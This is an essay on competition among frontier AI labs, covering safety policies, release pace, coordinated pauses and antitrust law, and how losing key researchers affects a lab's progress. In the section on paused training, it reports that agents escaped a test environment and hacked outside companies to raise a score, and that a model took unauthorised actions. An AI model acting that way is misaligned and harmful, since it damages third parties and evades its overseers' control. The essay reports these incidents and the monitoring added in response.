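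The new policy does make Anthropic explain itself more often. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk that other labs already create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its board. The approval requirement makes it harder to use a rival as a casual excuse, although the board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance.

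Competition may also have helped spread safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Anthropic takes this as evidence of a "race to the top", in which labs try to match each other's safeguards. The timing is consistent with that view, though both companies had their own reasons to worry about the same dangers. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such policies, so a lab can no longer drop its policy just because a rival has none.

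### Faster releases and shorter tests

Labs release models quickly. Google, for example, released four in seven weeks. But short intervals between releases are weak evidence that rivals make each other hurry, because a new version may be only a small improvement, and a company can finish a model early and choose when to announce it.

Demand and better tools would have sped up releases even without competition. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz (2026) still found this disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A monopolist with such fast-growing demand would also want to improve its product often. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and this may well have shortened development regardless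 of what rivals did. Competition probably influences which week a model comes out, but its effect on how much models improve in a year is much less clear.

There is little public evidence on testing time. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is second-hand, and shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, because OpenAI's framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews and automation could save time without lowering standards. A lab could also spend the saved time on more tests, but a close rival gives it a reason to release the model sooner instead.

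Anthropic gave a different reason for changing its own testing schedule. In October 2024 it doubled the time it could spend improving a model before it had to run a full new assessment, from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or developing better methods. This may be true, but the change also meant fewer interruptions for a company trying to move quickly, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

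Anthropic notes that studies such as its biology trial take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The same problem would arise at any developer whose models improve faster than people can run laboratory experiments. Competition makes the problem worse if it stops the developer from waiting for the results.

Labs' internal testing dates could help separate these causes. If a lab tested similar models for less time when a rival's release was imminent, that would be much better evidence of competition's effect than the interval between launches.

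### A model withheld and training paused

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic held back general release and gave only selected access to the model. In the founders' letter that opens its share prospectus, it said that waiting for better safeguards meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). The letter is meant to attract investors, and outsiders can't easily check how much revenue the company lost.

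Caution can also be good business. Gadinis points out that Anthropic sells mainly to companies such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which value predictability, and has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it benefits when people spend more time with its chatbot, and a less restricted chatbot is more engaging. In the prospectus it filed after absorbing xAI, SpaceX presented Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users more flexibility and control. Competition can therefore favour more or less caution, depending on who the customers are, though even cautious customers can see little of what happens during training.

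OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after security incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

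Both companies also changed how they work. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security work. This was a sacrifice, because its rivals were improving their products.

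These pauses are weak evidence of restraint under competition. A company without rivals would also have had reason to stop after its models broke into other people's systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and find the fault. Nolan reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning as a source of the problem, since it can teach a model to raise its score by cheating or doing harm. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. A lab without rivals could train a model with the same faults, though a lab in a hurry has less time to catch them.

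The two pauses also came close together, so neither company gained a long period of uninterrupted work from the other's pause. By mid-November both had released models at the top of the Epoch index, though nobody knows what those models would have scored without the pauses. A harder test of whether a lab can pause and keep up would be for one to stop for several months, without an accident forcing it to, while its closest rival kept training.

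Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, called the pauses "a good first step". He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions made after something has gone wrong.

### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic had proposed a common slowdown before these incidents. Its Anthropic Institute wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement, published on 4 June 2026, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a conditional prediction of Anthropic's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

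According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts and ends the pause, and who decides. Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious labs catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

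Over the summer, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Employees of several labs called for government help with pacing in their statement "Pacing the Frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the June essay. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that extra spending on safety was no longer enough and that "we must slow the pace" of improvement.

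Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles include independent evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

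In its prospectus, filed on 26 October as *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it may delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use, but also that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A prospectus is a sales document, but companies list possible dangers in it at length because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic describes this as a risk and does not say that it has already happened.

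Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. He also reads Anthropic's central business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic has offered to slow the work it tells investors it needs. The two positions are compatible if every lab slows down together, but without an agreement, the prospectus gives investors reason to expect that Anthropic will keep going.

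Anthropic's financial commitments add to the pressure. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so a long pause would leave Anthropic paying for machines it could not fully use. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards calculate the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. The commitments would create this pressure even without rivals, but competition helps explain why they are so large.

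Anthropic's unusual governance gives it some protection from investor pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, while the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could therefore accept a costly delay even if other shareholders objected, but nobody outside the company could make them do so.

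Some critics see the calls for pacing as business strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. The company had just finished two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept every lab in its current position would protect the leader. Karpf therefore asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

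The objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown would be bad. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind Anthropic, also responded favourably to the proposal. They may share Amodei's worry, or they may see a slowdown as a chance to catch up. Anthropic's sincerity would be easier to judge if it accepted rules that also applied when it was behind.

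### Whether competitors may agree to pause

Labs that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition (the "rule of reason"). But they condemn some agreements automatically, including many in which competitors limit what they produce. An agreed pause resembles such a limit, because the labs would promise not to develop or release products. Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court might therefore treat a pause as illegal "per se", without considering the labs' reasons for it.

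The danger depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety standards. Felstead compares three versions:

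- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but labs can ignore it.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
- The labs sign a formal agreement with each other. This carries the most risk, because they openly promise to limit their output.

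To make a pause work, labs would need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, checks, and penalties for cheating. These same features would help to prove an illegal agreement. Anthropic's published promises about rivals look legally safer than a contract because no other lab has agreed to anything. If several labs published matching promises, however, a court might ask whether they had in effect reached an agreement.

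The labs also could not be sure of winning with an argument about safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make their work worse and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people outside any transaction. But a lab's lawyers could advise against taking part, since even a successful defence might take years and losing could mean paying triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue if the federal government chose not to.

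This uncertainty gives labs both a real reason and a convenient excuse to avoid a formal agreement. It does not stop any lab from pausing alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. Felstead suggests that federal competition authorities could issue guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause. He considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

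The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments, so it is not a law. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

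These measures could give outsiders better information about how carefully each lab works, and a verified pause would also need that information. The deadlines Reuters reported cover safety teams, auditors and internal controls, not how fast companies may develop AI or when they must stop. A lab that agreed with its rivals to pause could not defend itself by saying the accord had legally required it.

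## How much does a research organisation lose when a key person leaves?

The race models show how a researcher's move could change the risk of disaster, but they assume a value for the researcher's contribution. Economists have come closest to measuring that contribution by studying what happened to scientists, inventors and firms after they lost someone to death or dismissal by a government. They usually find a modest loss that lasts for years and falls mainly on people who worked directly with that person. Almost none of this evidence comes from AI companies.

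### What leaves with the person

When a key person leaves, the organisation loses their tacit knowledge. Someone who has run hundreds of training experiments may recognise early that a run is about to fail, or remember why a promising idea didn't work two years ago. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) notes that new techniques often stay partly tacit until long after their discovery, and that close-knit teams pass them on. The loss should shrink as colleagues relearn what the person knew, and should be smaller if the person had time to teach a successor.

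Teaching a successor does less to preserve team-specific capital, the productivity that exists only while particular people work together. Two researchers who have shared projects for years know how to divide a problem and when to trust each other's results. A newcomer may be just as skilled but still has to build that working relationship.

A person's judgement about which ideas to pursue can matter far more than the hours they work. Suppose a lab has ten proposals, two of which would succeed, and enough computing power to test four at full size. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.8 good ideas on average. Someone who can always spot both before any testing raises that to 2. If that person leaves, the lab may not notice the loss for months, until the effects of its weaker choices show up in a finished model.

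Some people join an organisation to work with a prominent researcher and leave when that researcher does, so one resignation can cause several more. Even if nobody else leaves, the organisation may find it harder to recruit people of the same quality.

Finally, some people have the authority to settle disputes. Researchers disagree about which project should get the chips, often before there is enough evidence to decide. If everyone accepts one person's decision, work continues. Otherwise the lab may divide its computing power among competing projects, or lose the people whose project it rejects. A successor inherits only the authority that comes with the job title, not what the predecessor earned by being right.

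The best evidence on losing someone in authority concerns chief executives, not researchers. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, in *Do CEOs Matter?*, found that Danish firms became less profitable and grew more slowly after their chief executive died. The deaths of board members had no clear effect.

### Why economists study deaths

Resignations are poor evidence of how much a person contributed. Suppose a team's output is falling by 10% a year and its leader resigns because of the decline. Anyone comparing the years before and after would blame the resignation for a 10% fall that would have happened anyway. People also tend to leave after finishing a large project, when output would have dipped in any case.

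Other biases make departures look less harmful than they are. Employers try hardest to keep the people whose departure would do the most harm, so those who leave may be easier to replace than those who stay. A company that expects a resignation can also prepare for it, and some of the harm then comes before the departure.

A sudden death avoids most of these problems. An expected death is less useful for measuring the loss, because someone with a long illness may have worked less for years, and colleagues may already have found new collaborators. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 248 eminent scientists who died while active in research, then excluded 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death.

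A death may harm an organisation more than an orderly departure, because there is no handover and colleagues cannot ask the person questions afterwards. But when someone leaves for a competitor, colleagues may follow. Studies of deaths cannot measure that further loss, or what the new employer gains.

### Scientists who lost an eminent collaborator

*Superstar Extinction* starts with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the field, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. It identifies 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger. On average, the 112 died at 57 and had written papers with 47 colleagues on the faculty of American medical schools.

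This gave the researchers 5,267 surviving coauthors to follow. For 96% of them, the researchers found a similar scientist whose eminent coauthor had not died. They matched the two on career stage, past publications and how much they had worked with their eminent coauthor. If both groups had been developing in the same way, a gap that opened after the death was probably due to the death. The researchers estimated its size with the equation

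expected output = exp(β₀ + β₁D + age effect + year effect + pair effect).

Output is the number of papers a coauthor published in a year, with more weight for papers in frequently cited journals. D is 0 until the death and 1 from the following year. The age and year effects account for changes common to all scientists, and the pair effect accounts for lasting differences between pairs of coauthors. The proportional change in output after a death is e^β₁ − 1, so a β₁ of −0.086 means a fall of about 8.2%.

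The fall in surviving colleagues' output was smaller, but still statistically significant, when the researchers left out papers written with the dead scientist, so the colleagues had lost more than their joint papers. The decline took three or four years to become clear. The researchers suggest that colleagues were still working through the scientist's last ideas, and that many did not feel the loss until they had to apply for new grants. They found no sign of recovery.

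Most of these coauthors were no longer working with the person who died. On average, their last joint paper had appeared more than nine years earlier. People with ten or more joint papers lost only slightly more than occasional coauthors, and the difference was not statistically significant. Close collaborators also seem to have found other partners. Their output without the dead scientist rose by about 6%. This estimate is imprecise, and the rise offset only part of their loss.

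The researchers also tested whether eminent scientists mainly help their colleagues get money and contacts. Losses were no larger for former trainees, or for coauthors of scientists who had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Losses were largest among coauthors who had worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, and coauthors of the most cited scientists. The researchers conclude that the survivors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

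The coauthors' lost output adds up to a substantial loss for science, but only a small part of it falls on the dead scientist's own institution. If 47 coauthors each lose 8.2% of their output, the total equals the work of almost four average coauthors. Only about 12% of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the scientist. If they lost as much as the others, the institution lost the scientist's own work plus less than half of one average coauthor's. A company whose researchers mostly work with each other would bear nearly all of the loss.

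### Inventors, dismissed professors and ordinary workers

Commercial research relies more on close teams. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study the premature deaths of 4,714 inventors. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than similar people whose co-inventor had not died, and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

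Unlike the life scientists, inventors lost much more if they had worked closely with the person who died. The researchers ruled out general disruption at the firm as the main cause and attributed most of the decline to the loss of team-specific capital, which had grown as people worked together. This is probably the closest parallel to a frontier lab, where researchers work on joint projects for one employer. But patents and earnings measure the inventor's own career, and the employer may lose less if it can move the work to another team.

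A law of April 1933 led universities in Nazi Germany to expel Jewish scholars and political opponents, whatever the quality of their work. Some departments lost many people and others none, and the economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. In *Peer Effects in Science*, he found that losing good colleagues in the same department did not make professors less productive. The quality of their coauthors did affect their productivity, wherever those coauthors worked. PhD students suffered more from a weaker department, perhaps because they did not yet have contacts elsewhere.

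Losing scientists harmed departments as a whole. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compares Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with the Allied bombing of university buildings a decade later. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies) in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments eventually recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later, partly because they hired weaker people afterwards. This supports the idea that good researchers attract others.

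In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) examined 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at ordinary firms in Germany. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that firms could not simply hire a replacement from outside. The wage rise went to colleagues in the same occupation, who could take over the work. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations, apparently because their own work had become less valuable. Firms relied more on their existing staff where few outsiders had the right skills.

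### When others fill the gap

When a leading researcher is lost, their collaborators may produce less while other scientists produce more. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar fields whose leading scientists had survived. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in the affected fields. Other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

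Many of these newcomers had not worked in the field before, and they drew on different earlier research. The economists suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. A leading scientist can therefore make close colleagues more productive and also discourage people with other ideas. After the scientist's death, the field may recover or even improve while those colleagues remain less productive.

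This also explains why Waldinger found no harm to the professors who stayed, even though their departments declined. A department loses the work of everyone who leaves, and it may recruit less well for years. Those who remain can keep working as before if their most important collaborators are outside the department. When people depend on a particular partner, as inventors do, the damage is larger and a new hire doesn't quickly repair it.

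Hiring replacements would not be enough for a company to benefit from new ideas as a scientific field does. Newcomers to a field can usually apply for their own grants, but researchers at a lab need its managers to give them computing power. A lab might progress faster after losing a leader who had blocked a good alternative approach, but if the successor has the same preferences, the people with that approach may have to take it to another lab.

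### From universities to frontier labs

Most individual departures from a frontier lab are hard to detect in its output because the staff is so large. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers and loses one who has 47 collaborators. If the departure affects those collaborators as much as the deaths studied in *Superstar Extinction* did, the lab loses that person's work plus the equivalent of about four colleagues' work, or roughly 0.5% of its research output. Even if the researcher did the work of ten people, the loss would be only about 1.4%.

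Losses of that size would barely show on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a departure could do real damage that outsiders couldn't measure. If a lab gains 14 points a year, a departure would have to cut its annual progress by 7% to leave it one point lower than it would have been, and by about a fifth to create the three-point gap that Epoch AI can detect with near-certainty.

The calculation assumes that research is the sum of many people's separate work, so it fails if one person's decisions affect everyone else's work. For example, a leader's choice of design for a large training run can put the lab ahead or waste months of the whole lab's time. The studies of coauthors and inventors mostly miss this effect because the surviving colleagues could choose other projects. The study of chief executives suggests that the effect exists, though running a company is different from directing research.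 The typical loss at a lab is therefore probably small, but a few people's departures could matter much more.

The German comparison is less relevant to frontier AI because of the computing power it requires. In the 1930s and 1940s, a scientist who lost a laboratory could continue with theory or borrow equipment, but nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of chips. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced AI coding agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

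By that measure, losing a tenth of the computing power would hurt more than losing a tenth of the staff. In Waldinger's data, by contrast, losing a tenth of the scientists did about four times as much harm as losing a tenth of the buildings. The comparison is rough, and OpenAI's question was hypothetical. A manager who had to cut 40% of a team would keep its best members, so the answers show how much researchers value average colleagues, not key ones.

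Labs have other advantages over a university department. They can offer a replacement very high pay and quickly move people between projects. Their code and the results of past experiments stay on the company's systems, whereas a university scientist's unfinished ideas may exist only in private notes. But few people have trained a model at the largest scale, and the German worker study suggests that firms struggle most to replace staff when outsiders with the right skills are scarce.

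### When AI does part of the research

AI agents now do much of the routine work at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did. People still set research priorities, chose which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

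OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. An invented example shows why this could make some people more important. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of coding and experiments and 20 hours of deciding what to do. If the best decision-maker leaves and the decisions take twice as long, the project takes 120 hours instead of 100, or 20% longer. Now suppose agents make the coding and experiments four times faster, cutting the original project to 40 hours. The same departure raises that to 60 hours, or 50% longer. The lab is still faster than it was without agents, but it depends more on the person who left.

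AI agents may reduce the loss when other staff leave. Fixing problems with OpenAI's internal research systems used to require help from experienced colleagues, but the company's agents are now good at it. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from OpenAI, but it suggests that agents now supply some of the know-how that a lab once lost when an engineer left.

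AI agents can take over some kinds of work more reliably than others. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users, so a specialist in writing that code is still hard to replace. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that some of that improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

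Agents may also widen the differences in output between colleagues. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, compared with $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. If the heaviest users are unusually good at directing agents, the lab would lose far more than one person's work when one of them left. But high spending can also come from expensive models or wasteful habits. The agents remain after the person leaves, and their saved instructions and results could help a successor take over.

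Whether key people stay important depends mostly on how soon AI can choose good ideas as well as test them. OpenAI staff who were interviewed still criticised AI agents' research judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped to produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These accounts come from staff at one company, who may misremember where an idea came from.

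Google's account of its own progress changed over the autumn. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and correct its successors, so the laboratory still relied on those scientists.

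The strongest outside evidence of a speed-up is METR's study of Anthropic, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated rate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

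A delay sets a lab back further when progress is faster. At 14 index points a year, a month's delay after a departure leaves a lab about 1.2 points behind where it would have been. At 1.9 times that pace, the gap is 2.2 points, enough to change the order of closely matched competitors. But agents might shorten the delay by helping the remaining staff take over the work, so the net loss could be larger or smaller.

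For now, automation probably makes a lab less dependent on people who build and repair things, and more dependent on the few who decide what to build. That could change within a few years, since OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even then, labs may need people whose authority others accept. Agents can produce evidence for and against a risky training run, but at OpenAI people still decide whether to stop it, and they may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

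## Have frontier developers fallen behind after losing key people?

Studies of scientists who died suggest that most single departures would affect a lab too little for outsiders to notice. But since 2024, several labs have each lost many senior people within months, and the effects of those losses should be easier to see. OpenAI kept setting records after its losses, and Alibaba's Qwen team narrowed the gap with the leaders. Meta and xAI fell further behind, though both had other problems at the time. Google DeepMind lost much of its leadership in the summer of 2026, too recently for any effect to show in its models.

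### One measure for six labs

The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure every case in the same way. For each lab, it gives the distance between a model's score and the highest score any model had reached by its release, first for a leading model from around the time the main departures began and then for a later one. If a lab keeps pace with the frontier, the distance stays the same even though its own scores rise. The distances come from Epoch AI's dated scores, except for Gemini 4 Argon's, which comes from a later version of the index.

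| Lab | Main departures | Earlier model | Points behind the record | Later model | Points behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to September 2024 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 0 |
| Meta, before its hiring campaign | 2023 to early 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 1.0 | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 11.6 |
| Meta, after its hiring campaign | Late 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 11.6 | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 6.0 |
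| Thinking Machines | October 2025 to March 2026 | None | – | Inkling-Small (July 2026) | 12.3 |
| xAI | February to March 2026 | Grok 4.20 (February 2026) | 4.1 | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 6.3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | March 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Plus (February 2026) | 9.0 | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) | 6.1 |
| Google DeepMind | June to August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 7.3 | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | About 3 |

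At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point represents a little under a month of progress. Changes of a point or two mean little, because every score is an estimate. The later model came 18 months after the departures at OpenAI, about five months after those at xAI and Qwen, and two to four months after those at Google.

### OpenAI after 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, six months after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. In August TechCrunch reported that one co-founder, John Schulman, was leaving for Anthropic and that another, Greg Brockman, was taking extended leave. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned in September. *Thinking Machines Lab* (Veeravalli, 2026) reports that she then recruited Schulman and two OpenAI research vice-presidents, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng, for her own company. By February 2025 the company had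 about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI.

OpenAI's models show no obvious damage. From October 2024 to June 2026, nine of the 12 models that set a new record on the index were OpenAI's. Google took the record at the end of March 2025, but OpenAI regained it about two weeks later.

OpenAI's leads became shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The departures of 2024 cannot have started this trend, because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, before Sutskever left. An earlier departure may have started it, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, but the effect on OpenAI's lead would have taken years to appear.

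OpenAI's good results in 2025 were also partly the work of people who had already left. It released its first reasoning models in the same month that Murati resigned, so she and many of her later recruits were at OpenAI while it developed the method that kept it ahead. The people who stayed still had to improve on that method, and did so several times.

Losing key people could also cause slower harm that is harder to see. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (August 2026) that OpenAI had overcome problems with pre-training, the large first stage in which a model learns from text. Losing experienced people might have contributed to those problems, but so might an unlucky design choice, and nobody has published evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

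### Meta's losses and its hiring campaign

Meta nearly caught the leaders in July 2024, when its largest Llama 3.1 model came within a point of the record, but nine months later Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind. Many of the people who started the Llama project left between 2023 and 2025. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the original paper, co-founded the French company Mistral AI in 2023, and in May 2025 Business Insider counted only three of the paper's 14 authors still at Meta. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research division, announced her departure days before Llama 4 came out, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025).

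The timing fits the idea that Meta fell behind because its people left, although Lample and Lacroix had gone well before Llama 3.1 did so well. Much of the later gap came from Meta being late to develop models that reason at length before answering. Maverick could not do this, and it was only 4.6 points behind GPT-4.5, OpenAI's strongest model without that ability. The departed authors might have pushed Meta towards reasoning sooner, or they might have overlooked it too.

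Meta then spent heavily to try to recover its position. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, top researchers had received offers of signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

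Meta lost some of its existing staff as a result of the newcomers' arrival. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after Meta asked him to report to Wang. LeCun raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, and recruited most of its founding team from Meta's research organisation. Meta also dissolved the Llama team and cut about 600 jobs in research and infrastructure.

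Ten months after the new division began, Meta's Muse Spark had halved the gap to the record left by Llama 4. Meta had not narrowed the gap further by August 2026, when a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, was 7.3 points behind. By October, Meta was more competitive on office and professional work. Its Muse Wonder scored 1,770 on Artificial Analysis's test of such work, about the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

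Meta's new staff probably helped it recover, but so did money and time. Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. By the time its recruits arrived, DeepSeek had shown other companies how to train a reasoning model, so Meta could catch up partly by adopting a known method. Outsiders can't tell how much Meta would have recovered with its old team and the new budget.

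Keeping the recruits has also been difficult. Andrew Tulloch left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines, then joined Meta in October 2025. He had at first turned down an offer from Meta that the Wall Street Journal reported could reach $1.5 billion over six years if all the bonuses and shares paid out. Meta called that figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", and nobody has disclosed what he eventually accepted.

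Andrew Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, which cites reports by Semafor and the Journal. The Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it. He reportedly waited to leave until Meta had launched an AI agent called Muse. Meta had his help for almost a year, including during the release of Muse Spark, but a competitor may benefit from what he learned there.

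### Thinking Machines Lab

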